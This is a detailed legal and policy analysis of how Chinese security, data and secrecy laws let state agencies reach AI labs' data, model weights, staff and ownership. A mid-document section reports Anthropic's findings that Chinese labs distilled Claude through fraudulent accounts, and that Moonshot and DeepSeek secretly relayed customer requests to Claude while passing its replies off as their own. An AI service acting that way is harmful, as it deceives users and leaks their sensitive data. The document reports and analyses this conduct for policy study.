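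A firm with important data must appoint someone responsible for it and send regular risk assessments to its regulator. As DigiChina described the draft, the reports would cover what important data a company holds and how much, how it collects, stores and uses the data, and what risks it faces. This helps the state get access, because an officer who doesn't know what data a lab has can start with the regulator's copy of the report. A private lab with important data therefore has to report much of what a state-run lab would routinely tell its ministry.

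Article 24 adds a national security review of data activities that affect, or may affect, national security. DigiChina noted that the draft named no agency to run the review and thought either the CAC or the police might end up in charge. The role went largely to the CAC, which in 2022 brought online platforms' data activities into its existing cybersecurity review. The MSS and the police also take part in that review.

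The Data Security Law makes the outcome of a security review final, so a company cannot challenge it in court. The DiDi review began two months before the law took effect, which suggests that the CAC thought its existing powers were sufficient.

### Do prompts, training sets and weights count as data?

Article 3 of the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form. This definition clearly covers both the prompts that users type into a chatbot and the sets of data used to train it. The 2025 regulations confirm this for training data by specifically requiring generative AI providers to keep it secure.

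The statute doesn't mention models, so its coverage of model weights as data is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Weights are an electronic file that records what training extracted from the training data. Models can sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which is hard to explain unless the weights are, at least in part, a record of that text.

The Cybersecurity Law also appears to cover model weights. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the current text by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, defines "network data" as electronic data "collected, stored, transmitted, processed, and generated through networks". The law's definition of a network is broad enough to include a cluster of linked computers, such as those that produce model weights.

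A lab's lawyer could argue that model weights are a tool made with information rather than data, and that Chinese law has separate export controls for technology. The argument is reasonable, but it would do little to stop a Chinese agency from obtaining the weights. If weights are data, an officer can obtain them under Article 35 of the Data Security Law with strict approval. If they aren't, the officer can use the Intelligence Law's power to take "materials", which needs only ordinary approval. Treating weights as data would therefore give the lab slightly more protection.

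The classification matters more when weights leave the country. Chinese labs have released many open-weight models, and each release would have needed an export assessment if officials regarded the weights as important data. No such assessment is publicly known, so officials probably don't treat ordinary weights as important data, although the weights may still count as data.

That could change quickly, because an authority could add the weights of very capable models to a catalogue without the legislature amending the law. A model that a police force had fine-tuned on its own case files would already be a good candidate for protection, because of what someone might extract from it.

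### Technical support for the police and state security

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security organs when those agencies lawfully safeguard national security or investigate crimes. The duty dates from 2017. Most older commentary calls it Article 28, its number until an amendment took effect on January 1, 2026.

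"Network operator" means anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. An AI lab meets this definition in several ways. Unlike Article 35 of the Data Security Law, Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law does not mention approval.

Suppose the officer from the Hangzhou bureau returns and asks which of the lab's users have been asking about a particular missile factory. Copying all the chat logs would count as retrieving data, which needs strict approval under Article 35. But the officer could instead ask the lab's engineers to search the logs themselves and flag any future questions on the subject. That looks like technical support, for which Article 30 requires no approval. The resulting list of names is also data, and a careful lawyer would insist that Article 35 applies to it, but the lab may not have a lawyer present to object.

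The Cybersecurity Law also helps ensure that there are records to search. Article 23 requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs cover network operation and security incidents, so they need not contain conversations, but they can help show who connected and when. Article 26 requires phone companies to check their customers' real identities, so a chatbot account opened with a Chinese mobile number can be traced to a named person.

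The five main routes into a lab's files and systems differ quite a lot on paper:

| Provision | Who may use it | What the firm must provide | Approval in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Law, Article 14 | State security; police and military intelligence | Support, assistance and cooperation | None mentioned |
| Intelligence Law, Article 16 | The same bodies | Files, materials and articles | Approval, and credentials shown |
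| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Police and state security | Data | "Strict approval procedures" |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Police and state security | Technical support and assistance | None mentioned |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 51 | CAC and other regulators | Cooperation with lawful inspections | None mentioned |

An agency can choose among these provisions, and the one with the strictest approval requirement is one of the easiest to avoid. None of the penalty articles in the amended Cybersecurity Law mentions Article 30, although a firm that refuses to hand over data can be fined under the Data Security Law.

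The one limit in the Cybersecurity Law that a lab might want to cite is Article 32, which lets the CAC and other regulators use information obtained through cybersecurity work only to safeguard cybersecurity. Read literally, this would stop the CAC from collecting a lab's chat logs in an inspection and passing them to the MSS for an unrelated intelligence operation. But the Intelligence Law requires state bodies to cooperate with the MSS, and an official who breaks Article 32 faces only internal discipline. A lab would probably never learn that the CAC had passed on its logs.

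The 2026 amendment also put AI into the law for the first time. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting basic AI research, algorithms, training data resources and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms, monitoring risks more closely, strengthening "security supervision" and supporting the use of AI for cyber defence. The article gives labs no new duty to hand anything over.

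The statutory commitment to the security supervision of AI may matter later because it gives ministries a basis for adding to labs' duties. Article 3, also new, places cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership and Xi's holistic concept of national security.

### The CAC investigation of September 2026

In September 2026, the CAC acted against two of China's best-known private labs over data that had gone where it should not have. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published on September 10 by Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, prompted the action.

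The report accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot, both between May and July. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, 3.4 million to Zhipu and about 400,000 to Xiaomi. It gave no totals for SenseTime, which had bought transcripts from data vendors, or MiniMax, which had set up a reseller of American models through a shell company.

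Two of the labs copied an American model's answers in a way that posed a problem for Chinese data regulators, who would not normally object to the copying itself. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them. Over ten days, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users who reached its models through coding tools. Both labs kept exchanges to use as training data.

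*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) described all seven companies as relaying customer requests. But Anthropic's detailed findings describe live relaying only by Moonshot and DeepSeek, while Xiaomi saved its users' conversations and replayed them through Claude later.

Whatever those customers typed therefore went to an American company, and some of them worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic judged one Kimi user likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army. That user uploaded surveillance material on one person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Another user, an engineer at a large state-owned enterprise, exposed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies.

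DeepSeek's relayed traffic included work on a case management system for a city police bureau, including a tool that used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records. It also contained a Chinese technology company's plans for its flagship AI programme and live credentials for a Russian government database.

Anthropic competes with these labs and wants distillation stopped, so it had a motive to make the episode look as bad as possible. The attribution to the army is Anthropic's own judgment. But the examples are specific, and the CAC evidently thought them worth checking.

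The Information reported the investigation in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing unnamed people with knowledge of it. Stan quotes Jing Yang, one of the story's reporters, as writing that the CAC summoned all seven companies and then "quickly zeroed in" on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in the report. By September 22, regulators had questioned staff at both labs, and neither lab had commented publicly.

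The Russian state outlet Sputnik gave more detail in *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a summary of Western press reports. It said the CAC sent people to both companies' offices and interviewed executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was. The government reportedly worried that sensitive military, police and corporate data had reached the Americans in breach of China's data security rules.

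The CAC did all this without a court. Stan points out that it doesn't need one to act and can order a product withdrawn. None of these accounts gives the legal basis, but two articles of the Cybersecurity Law are obvious candidates. Article 51 requires operators to cooperate with inspections, and Article 58 lets provincial or higher authorities summon the head of a company whose network has a significant security risk or has suffered an incident. The Data Security Law includes a similar power to summon.

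The choice of targets fits the law fairly well. Alibaba ran by far the largest campaign, but Anthropic did not accuse it of passing live customer requests to Claude. Alibaba's size may also have protected it, though there is no evidence of that. Article 36 of the Data Security Law would not have applied, because it covers data given to foreign judicial and law enforcement bodies, and Anthropic is neither. The more likely breach is exporting important data without a security assessment, and footage from cameras outside military sites would be hard to exclude from that category.

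Once the data was on Anthropic's servers, however, American agencies could seek it under American law without asking Beijing. Anthropic also shares intelligence from its investigations with authorities where it thinks that appropriate. The relaying therefore made it possible to bypass the permission that Article 36 requires.

The episode suggests that the party-state does not see everything its private labs do. The CAC had been investigating AI applications since April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security*, and on July 6 it announced first results that involved DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Huawei and Xiyu, the company behind MiniMax. Anthropic observed DeepSeek's campaign in July, and Moonshot's had been running since May. Perhaps some officials knew about the relaying and let it continue, but it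 is hard to believe they would knowingly let army surveillance footage go to an American company. More probably, the CAC had the power to investigate but did not know where to look until Anthropic made the campaigns public.

It also shows two private labs putting their own training needs ahead of state secrecy, though they may not have noticed what was in the traffic, since an automated relay forwards requests without checking their contents. A state-run lab might have made the same mistake, but it would have had less reason to save money this way, and its police and military customers would probably have had more say over where their data went.

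Rahmoune (2026) reported in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* that other Chinese AI companies began auditing themselves after news of the investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot broke. These audits may be the investigation's main effect, because the maximum fine under Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law for security failures that lead to a large-scale data leak is 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000), a small sum for either lab. Other statutes allow much larger fines, such as the one DiDi received.

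No penalty or formal finding appears to have become public by early December 2026, and Moonshot, at least, continued to release products. On October 27, the state-owned *China Daily* published a friendly article, *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (孙, 2026), which praised the new version's coding and noted that Moonshot had deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

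## Espionage investigations and secrecy duties inside firms

As far as outsiders know, only the internet regulator investigated the military surveillance footage that reached Anthropic through Moonshot. The MSS could conceivably have treated it as an espionage case, because the revised Counter-espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers much more than classified documents.

### What counts as espionage

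The 2014 version of the law covered stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing "state secrets or intelligence". In the National People's Congress' official translation, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), Article 4 of the revised law adds "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". None of the law's 71 articles defines "interests". The translation is slightly looser than the Chinese, which has "security *and* interests" (国家安全和利益), so a defence lawyer could argue that a document must bear on both. But the official list of security domains includes the economy, data and AI, so few documents would bear on only one.

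The phrase "national security and interests" also appears in the definition of a state secret. Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a state secret is a matter that has a vital bearing on national security and interests, that officials have identified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited number of people may know for a set time. The Counter-espionage Law now uses the first part of that definition without the other two. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that information related to national security and interests now has the same protections as state secrets. An employee who checks a document for a secrecy marking still can't tell whether an investigator will later decide that it concerned the national interest.

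The revision probably changed less than this suggests. In 2001, China's Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence", for the crime of passing it abroad, as matters that bear on national security and interests and that either have not been published or, under the rules, should not be. Courts could therefore already convict people over unclassified information. In 2022, a Chinese court sentenced Ian Stones, a British consultant, to five years in prison for illegally supplying intelligence to foreigners. The main effect of the new wording is that investigators no longer have to argue that a document counts as intelligence.

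The new category still has two limits. First, it covers only acts that a foreign organisation or person commits, instigates or funds, or in which someone in China colludes with them. A lab that sends its training recipe to another Chinese company is not spying under this clause. Moonshot would also be hard to fit into it, because Anthropic had neither asked for the footage nor wanted Moonshot as a customer. Second, providing the information must be "illegal", which presumably means that it breaks some other rule. But Article 4 ends with "other espionage activities", so an act outside these limits could still count as espionage.

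Article 70 matters more for a lab than the law's definition of espionage does, because it lets state security organs and the police use the law's provisions against other acts that endanger national security. An officer may therefore be able to inspect a lab's computers without alleging espionage.

### Inside an investigation

The law sets out separate powers, with different people to approve them:

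| Power | Article | Whom or what it covers | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | 24 | Any relevant person or organisation | Nobody, but officers must show work certificates |
| Inspect electronic equipment, facilities and programs | 25 | Any relevant person or organisation | Head of a city-level or higher state security organ |
| Consult and take documents, data and materials | 26 | Any relevant person or organisation | Head of a city-level or higher state security organ |
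| Summon someone for questioning | 27 | A person who has violated the law | Head of the department handling the case |
| Search people, belongings and premises | 28 | Those suspected of involvement in espionage | Head of a city-level or higher state security organ |
| Seal, seize or freeze property | 30 | Property suspected of use in espionage | Head of a city-level or higher state security organ |
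| Wiretapping and similar surveillance | 37 | Not specified | Not named, but the formalities must be "strict" |
| Enter restricted premises | 43 | Not specified | Not named |

"City-level" here means a city large enough to be divided into districts. Hangzhou is one, so the head of its state security bureau can approve almost everything on the list without asking Beijing.

Suppose the bureau hears that a visiting researcher at a private lab has been copying training notes for a foreign competitor. Two officers arrive, because Article 31 requires at least two for most of these measures. Once they show their certificates at reception, Article 43 lets them enter the ordinary offices. They need approval to enter a restricted area, which might include the server room. They can question the researcher's colleagues straight away.

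Article 25 lets the officers examine the lab's laptops, servers and software with the bureau chief's signature. If they find something that endangers national security, such as an insecure remote login, they must order the lab to fix it, and they may seal or seize the equipment if the lab doesn't. Article 26 lets them take the training notes, access logs and chat records. Neither step requires the lab itself to be under suspicion. The 2014 law already let officers inspect electronic equipment and take files, but the revision added data and programs. The law firm Faegre Drinker highlighted both powers for its clients in *China Enacts Updated Counterespionage Law, Increasing Risks for Multinationals Operating in China* (2023).

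Under Article 32, anyone the officers approach for evidence must answer truthfully and "may not refuse". The article makes no exception for trade secrets, promises of confidentiality to customers, or answers that would incriminate the speaker. The officers may summon the researcher and question them for up to eight hours, or 24 in a complex case that may lead to detention or a criminal charge. They may not issue one summons straight after another. These limits offer little protection once the bureau opens a criminal case, because the Criminal Procedure Law lets investigators confine a person suspected of endangering state security at a location of their choosing for up to six months.

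Telecom and internet companies have an additional duty under Article 41. They must give "necessary support and assistance" when state security organs lawfully investigate espionage, and the article sets no approval step for the request. A lab that runs a public chatbot is very probably an internet service provider for this purpose, so the bureau could ask the lab to help trace a suspicious user. In an emergency, Article 36 lets the MSS order the firms concerned to suspend a service, which could include the chatbot.

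On paper, the Counter-espionage Law protects a firm better than the other security statutes do. It specifies who must approve taking data, whereas the Data Security Law refers only to "strict approval procedures". Officers may take only what they need for the assignment, and Article 11 lets them use it only for counter-espionage work. They must also film any search or seizure in which they collect important evidence. These rules should discourage planted evidence and casual theft, but the agency still approves its own requests, as it does under the Data Security Law.

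### Duties of a firm that nobody suspects

Most labs will never be investigated, but all of them have standing duties. Article 12 makes every enterprise responsible for its own precautions against espionage, which include putting safeguards in place, educating staff about national security, and organising them to "guard against and stop espionage". Article 16 requires any organisation or citizen that discovers spying to report it promptly, and Article 8 requires all organisations and citizens to support counter-espionage work and keep its secrets.

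An ordinary company can probably satisfy Article 12 with an annual training session, a visitor policy and sensible access controls. If it neglects these, the MSS first orders it to improve. It is harder to judge when the reporting duty applies, because the definition of espionage is so vague. An engineer who sees a colleague discussing an unreleased model with a foreign recruiter can't easily tell whether this is spying, a breach of contract or an innocent conversation. Since 2022, the MSS has also offered rewards of more than 100,000 yuan for the most valuable tips.

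Much of the detail is in lower-level rules. Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know about China's Counter-Espionage Law* lists State Council implementing rules, MSS regulations on security precautions, and local regulations in places including Shanghai, where MiniMax is based, and Zhejiang, where DeepSeek is based.

Articles 17 to 20 put extra duties on "key entities vulnerable to espionage". A key entity must set up an internal system of precautions, assign responsibilities to departments and staff, and isolate or reinforce places where it keeps confidential material. It must meet technical standards for its networks and check that former employees with secrecy obligations still observe them.

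The MSS's 2021 regulations, rather than the statute, set out how a firm becomes a key entity. State security organs draw up the list with other departments and notify each entity in writing. They consider its industry, access to secrets, foreign contacts and any past security incidents. Key entities must also brief employees before trips abroad and interview them when they return.

No AI lab has announced that it is on the list, and a listed lab would have little reason to. The MSS has probably listed at least one leading developer, because several serve state customers and all have foreign competitors trying to hire their staff. That is an inference from the criteria, though, and other companies may matter more to the MSS.

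### State secrets and work secrets

The State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024 and in force since May, protects information that officials have formally classified. The revision kept the previous definition of a state secret, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). The law lists science and technology among the fields it covers. It has three levels of secrecy and normally limits classification to 30, 20 or 10 years, depending on the level (Chinese text in NPC Observer's comparison chart, 2024).

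Article 5 obliges every enterprise and citizen to guard state secrets, but most of the law's detailed duties fall on "organs and units" (机关、单位), meaning state bodies and entities that handle state secrets. A private lab with no classified work is not one of these, but it becomes one, at least for that work, if it takes a classified contract from the police or army. Some kinds of classified business require a government secrecy licence. Employees in classified posts must pass vetting that covers their "political quality", and they need permission to travel abroad. After they leave these posts, they face restrictions on new jobs and travel for a period.

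The revision also introduced "work secrets". Article 64 covers information that an organ or unit produces or obtains while performing its functions and that is not a state secret but would have some adverse effect if leaked. Separate measures are supposed to set out how to protect this information, but none appear to be public, so the boundary of the category and companies' exact duties are unknown.

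Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* describes most of the 2024 changes as modernisation that makes little difference to businesses, except for those on work secrets. Geotechnopolit's blog post *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that foreigners have overreacted to China's security laws and that even work secrets mainly concern officials. China's civil service law has required officials to keep work secrets since 2005, and the United States has a comparable category, "controlled unclassified information". The post still says that the future measures should avoid burdening ordinary businesses.

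The wording of Article 64 supports most of this argument, because Chinese drafters usually use "performing functions" for public bodies, not companies. But Geotechnopolit goes too far in treating the secrecy rules as rules for government staff, because a company that handles state secrets is also a "unit". Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* more accurately says that the revision mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets, but warns that other companies may pick up protected information by dealing with them.

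AI labs deal with work secrets. If a city government gives a lab its internal complaints records to train a customer service bot, some of those records could be work secrets. The city would have a duty to protect them and would probably pass that duty on to the lab by contract. The lab might then be unable to show the training data to an outside safety researcher, even though none of it is classified.

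Article 36 of the State Secrets Law could matter more to AI than the rules on work secrets do. It requires organs and units to tighten security for data that becomes a state secret when combined or linked, and requires the secrecy authorities to guard against such leaks. Training a large model combines enormous amounts of data. Nobody seems to have applied the article to a model trained on public text, and it would fit awkwardly, but a model that could work out a military unit's location from scattered public records is close to what the drafters were worried about.

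### How a lab's own research could become secret

If a private lab finds a training method that halves the cost of its next model and writes it up internally, the method is a trade secret from the start. It becomes a state secret only if a body with the power to classify it does so. The state secrets authority's 2025 classification rules require classification to be based on official lists of secret matters, which specify each item's name, level, duration and permitted audience. Officials have to publish those lists only "within a relevant range", so a lab may not be able to read the one that covers AI, if one exists.

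A classified contract can make the lab's method secret more directly. Under Article 18 of the State Secrets Law, whatever a unit produces while carrying out a classified task takes its classification from that task. If the lab developed its method while adapting a model for the army, the method could be classified with the rest of the project, and the lab might lose the right to publish something it would soon have invented anyway. A founder who values openness therefore has good reason to keep military work in a separate team or turn it down.

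The Counter-espionage Law can apply to a method that nobody has classified. If an engineer secretly sells notes on the method to an American lab, a prosecutor could easily argue that they are data related to national interests, because AI is on the list of security domains. This is an inference from the law's text, and no published case has tested it on AI research.

A security evaluation would be even more sensitive. Suppose the lab tests an unreleased model's hacking skills and the model finds unknown flaws in software that runs Chinese power stations. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have barred anyone from giving details of an undisclosed software flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Giving the full report to a foreign auditor would therefore be illegal and would easily meet the "illegally providing" part of the espionage definition.

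The MSS has already taken an interest in such capabilities. Its head, Chen Yixin, published a list of six major AI risks in the CAC's journal in September 2026, as Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. The MSS would presumably therefore regard a Chinese lab's measurements of its own model as sensitive. The secrecy authorities seem to take a similar view. 任 (2026), in *“4·15”全民国家安全教育日*, an article for China's annual national security education day, wrote that secrecy work must cover every area into which national security expands.

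Foreign staff would be the first to notice a firm's secrecy duties, because state rules govern any disclosure of state secrets to foreign employees. A lab with classified projects would find it simplest to keep foreigners off them. A cautious manager might also exclude them from unclassified work on hacking or biology, since the law doesn't penalise a firm for excluding too many people.

Outside auditors are in a worse position. A foreign safety institute would want an unreleased model's test results, and perhaps the model itself. A lab that counts as a "unit" and is unsure whether something is a state secret can ask the national or provincial secrecy authority to decide. But the Counter-espionage Law has no procedure for clearing "data related to national interests" in advance. Article 38 provides for an official ruling only once a crime is suspected, and only on whether the material was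 a state secret or intelligence. The lab could seek informal approval from the CAC or its local state security bureau, but an official takes a risk only by saying yes. A Chinese auditor would avoid most of these problems, but could face the same secrecy duties when publishing its findings.

Espionage investigations and secrecy duties have not so far stopped Chinese AI labs from publishing a great deal. In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which included the cost of the main training run and the results of safety tests. Chinese labs have continued to release open-weight models since then. This suggests that the secrecy laws are not yet severely restricting ordinary AI research. The laws may still affect what labs leave out, particularly about dangerous capabilities, but labs everywhere withhold details for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell which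 omissions are due to the MSS.

### The cases so far

The best-known actions against businesses came before the revised law took effect, so they can't have relied on it. In March 2023, the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors and potential partners, and detained five Chinese employees. The foreign ministry said the firm was suspected of illegal business operations. The publicly known penalty was a fine of about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million), which Beijing's statistics bureau imposed for conducting foreign-related surveys without approval. The authorities had released all five employees by March 2025, and no espionage charge against them became public.

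Capvision was much more clearly a state security case. The Shanghai company runs an "expert network", which pays specialists to answer investors' questions by phone. In May 2023, state television showed officers searching its offices in several cities. According to the broadcast, Capvision had received more than $70 million from hundreds of foreign companies between 2017 and 2020 and had pressed its experts for sensitive information about defence and advanced technology. One of them, a researcher at a state-owned company, had received six years in prison for passing on state secrets and intelligence. Capvision promised to improve its compliance and stayed in business.

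Investors routinely use calls like these to learn about technology companies. A hedge fund might pay an AI engineer a few hundred dollars an hour to explain how many chips a lab has and how well its new model is training. The Capvision case is a more useful warning for that engineer than anything in the statute.

Later detentions have mostly involved individuals:

- In July 2025, a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drug maker Astellas to three and a half years for espionage. The authorities had detained him in March 2023.
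- In late 2023, officers in Hefei detained a South Korean engineer who had worked for Samsung and then for the Chinese memory chip maker CXMT. Korean media reported that he was suspected of passing CXMT's technology to South Korea, and that he was the first South Korean arrested under the revised law.
- In June 2026, the MSS publicised the case of a defence researcher surnamed Zhang, who had disclosed details of research projects while working as a paid consultant for a foreign company. According to Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026), Zhang escaped punishment by reporting the matter himself.

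The Hefei case is the closest parallel to an AI lab's situation because it involved a foreign engineer at CXMT, a Chinese company that matters to the country's technology plans. CXMT was the alleged victim. If the reports are right, the law protected its secrets from a rival abroad, and an AI lab's owners might welcome that protection.

Youlin Chen's case is more worrying for researchers. Chen is an American seismologist who has studied how to detect North Korean nuclear tests. By July 2026, Chen had been detained for nearly two years and faced trial on spying charges, according to AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026). The Pioneer's *China detains US Seismologist on espionage charges over nuclear test research* (2026) adds that the research used public data, involved Chinese academics and had US approval for release. Chen's wife and US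 officials say investigators repeatedly asked about the research. China denies that the detention is wrongful and has not explained the evidence, so the charges may rest on something else. If they do rest on the research, using public data and publishing the results did not protect Chen.

Nearly all the known cases concern information that reached foreigners or might have done. State media describe the law's use in the same way. *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision* (Liu, 2024), a *Global Times* review of the revised law's first year, presents it as a defence against foreign spies such as Britain's MI6. The known cases are not a fair sample, because the MSS chooses which ones to publicise and has strong reasons to choose cases of this kind. But if officers often used the law to take Chinese firms' technology for the state, foreign companies and governments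 would probably have heard about some of those cases, although a Chinese firm would be much less likely than Mintz to complain publicly.

No espionage or state secrets case against an AI lab appears to have become public by early December 2026. The closest in subject was the investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot, but it was run by the CAC rather than the MSS, and no reported charge involved spying. The MSS has so far mostly issued warnings about AI. In June 2026, it cautioned developers about grey-market services that relay requests to foreign AI models (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The warning came three months before Anthropic published its findings on Moonshot and DeepSeek.

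## Legal powers to keep staff, models and ownership in China

A founder could try to avoid these duties by leaving China. A start-up can move its headquarters to Singapore, its engineers can take jobs in California, and its owners can sell to an American buyer. Mannheimer Swartling argued that Chinese law might still apply to some of them, but Chinese officers cannot enter an office in Singapore and ask for the training notes.

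In 2026 the party-state made it harder to move AI staff, models and ownership out of China. The new powers mostly belong to economic ministries and the immigration authorities, not the MSS. Officials present them as a way to stop valuable technology leaking abroad and have not linked them to compelled assistance. But a duty to help the security services is much more useful to those services if the people, the models and the company have to stay within reach.

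### Exit bans for engineers

An exit ban is an official order that stops a person from leaving China. The State Council added to the published grounds for such bans in a regulation on exit and entry, Order No. 841, which the state news agency Xinhua published on July 31, 2026. Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*, dates its promulgation to July 22. It took effect on September 15. Most of its 19 articles deal with travel warnings, false documents and visa agents, but Article 4 sets out three grounds for keeping Chinese citizens in the country:

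| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's provincial government after a diplomatic mission or similar body has checked the facts | Six months to three years from the person's return |
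| Breaking export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | None given |

The technology ground is the one that matters to AI labs, and it is also the loosest. Officials only have to conclude that a violation "may" endanger security, and they can leave the ban open-ended. An engineer who breaks an export rule therefore has no assurance that the ban will end within three years of completing the penalty, as someone who gets a passport by fraud can expect.

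The authorities already had a broader power. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets State Council departments stop any citizen from leaving if they decide the departure may endanger national security or interests, even if the person has broken no rule. The new regulation's ground for exit bans does require a violation. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on trade controls, thinks the regulation gives such bans a clear legal basis whether or not anyone has violated export controls, but that describes the 2013 law better.

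*In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, concludes that officials may not ban people from leaving China solely because of their occupation or employer. This is true under Article 4, but an official who can't find a violation can still use the 2013 law.

Article 6 requires the body that imposes an exit ban to give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and of how to challenge it. The body may skip this if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because national security officially includes technology and AI, officials could apply the exception to almost any engineer at a leading lab. Some people would then learn of the ban only at the airport, from border officers who may pass on only what the deciding body has told them.

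An engineer can break the technology rules without carrying anything through customs. Song and Guan tell firms to consider whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could amount to moving controlled technology abroad. They single out AI researchers, core teams that relocate and employees who join foreign competitors, and advise firms to review key staff before trips and keep written records. If a firm follows this advice, its compliance department will stop some engineers from travelling before any official gets involved.

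Officials from three agencies gave Xinhua two main reasons for tightening the exit rules. Some citizens had left under false pretences to work in gambling or telecom fraud, and others had left in breach of the rules and then illegally transferred technology. The immigration agency denies that ordinary travellers have anything to fear (Global Times, *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel*, 2026).

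Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore was less reassured. Chong told AFP that security and criminal activity "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders would learn how China uses the rules only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). No ban on an AI engineer under the new technology ground appears to have become public by early December 2026.

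Article 4 covers only Chinese citizens, but foreign staff can also face exit bans. CISTEC points out that Article 28 of the 2013 law lets the authorities stop foreigners from leaving China if they are suspects or defendants in criminal cases, and that this could apply to a foreign employee accused of breaking export controls.

### Travel approval without a published rule

On May 26, 2026, months before the regulation appeared, Bloomberg reported that senior AI staff at private firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad, a restriction that goes further than anything in the regulation's text. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) attributes the restriction to fear that Western companies were poaching top talent. In late September, Bloomberg reported that some relatives of AI and chip specialists also needed permission, according to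 a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

No published rule appears to require these travel restrictions on senior AI staff and their families. Song and Guan point out that Order No. 841 does not create a general system of exit approval, and the order does not mention engineers' relatives. The State Secrets Law does require employees in classified posts to get permission to travel, so some lab staff who work on military or police contracts may have needed it all along. But that law would not explain a rule for senior AI staff in general, much less for their families.

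Song and Guan, writing about public officials, distinguish an employer's internal travel rules from a formal exit ban. An employer may require staff to ask before going abroad, or may keep their passports, but border officers will stop a traveller only if a competent authority has imposed a formal ban and notified them. If the reported approvals work the same way, an engineer who still had a passport could leave without permission and break no published law. The engineer would be taking a large risk, because the authorities could impose a formal ban after the next trip home, and the employer would have to explain itself to whoever gave the instruction.

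Civil servants and managers of state-owned enterprises have long needed similar permission for private trips. If Bloomberg's reports are right, the party-state now treats some employees of private labs much as it treats its own officials, though it has not changed their legal status. The reports do not specify who grants approval, how many people need it or how often it is refused. They are still good evidence of an unwritten restriction, because the two stories are consistent with each other and with the policy published afterwards, but they do not show that every researcher at Alibaba or DeepSeek is unable to leave China.

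Extending travel restrictions to relatives makes sense if the aim is to prevent emigration rather than accidental disclosure at conferences. A researcher may be much less willing to stay abroad after a business trip if their spouse and children can't follow. The restrictions also let officials withhold permission for family travel from a researcher or firm that displeases them.

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

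The best-documented attempt to leave China is by Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Its Chinese founders launched the product in March 2025 and moved the company to Singapore that summer. In December 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to buy Manus.

In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with the country's rules on export control, technology trade and outbound investment. In March, the authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to CISTEC. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion purchase, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026).

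Neither Reuters nor CISTEC gives the legal basis for the April order. The most likely basis is China's security review of foreign investment, which the planning agency runs with the commerce ministry. The 2021 review measures cover both direct and indirect foreign investment in China, so they can apply to a sale between a Singaporean and an American company if the target has a business or assets in China. If the reviewers prohibit a deal that has already been completed, the investors must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. Security review decisions are final under the Foreign Investment Law, so Meta would have had no appeal to a Chinese court.

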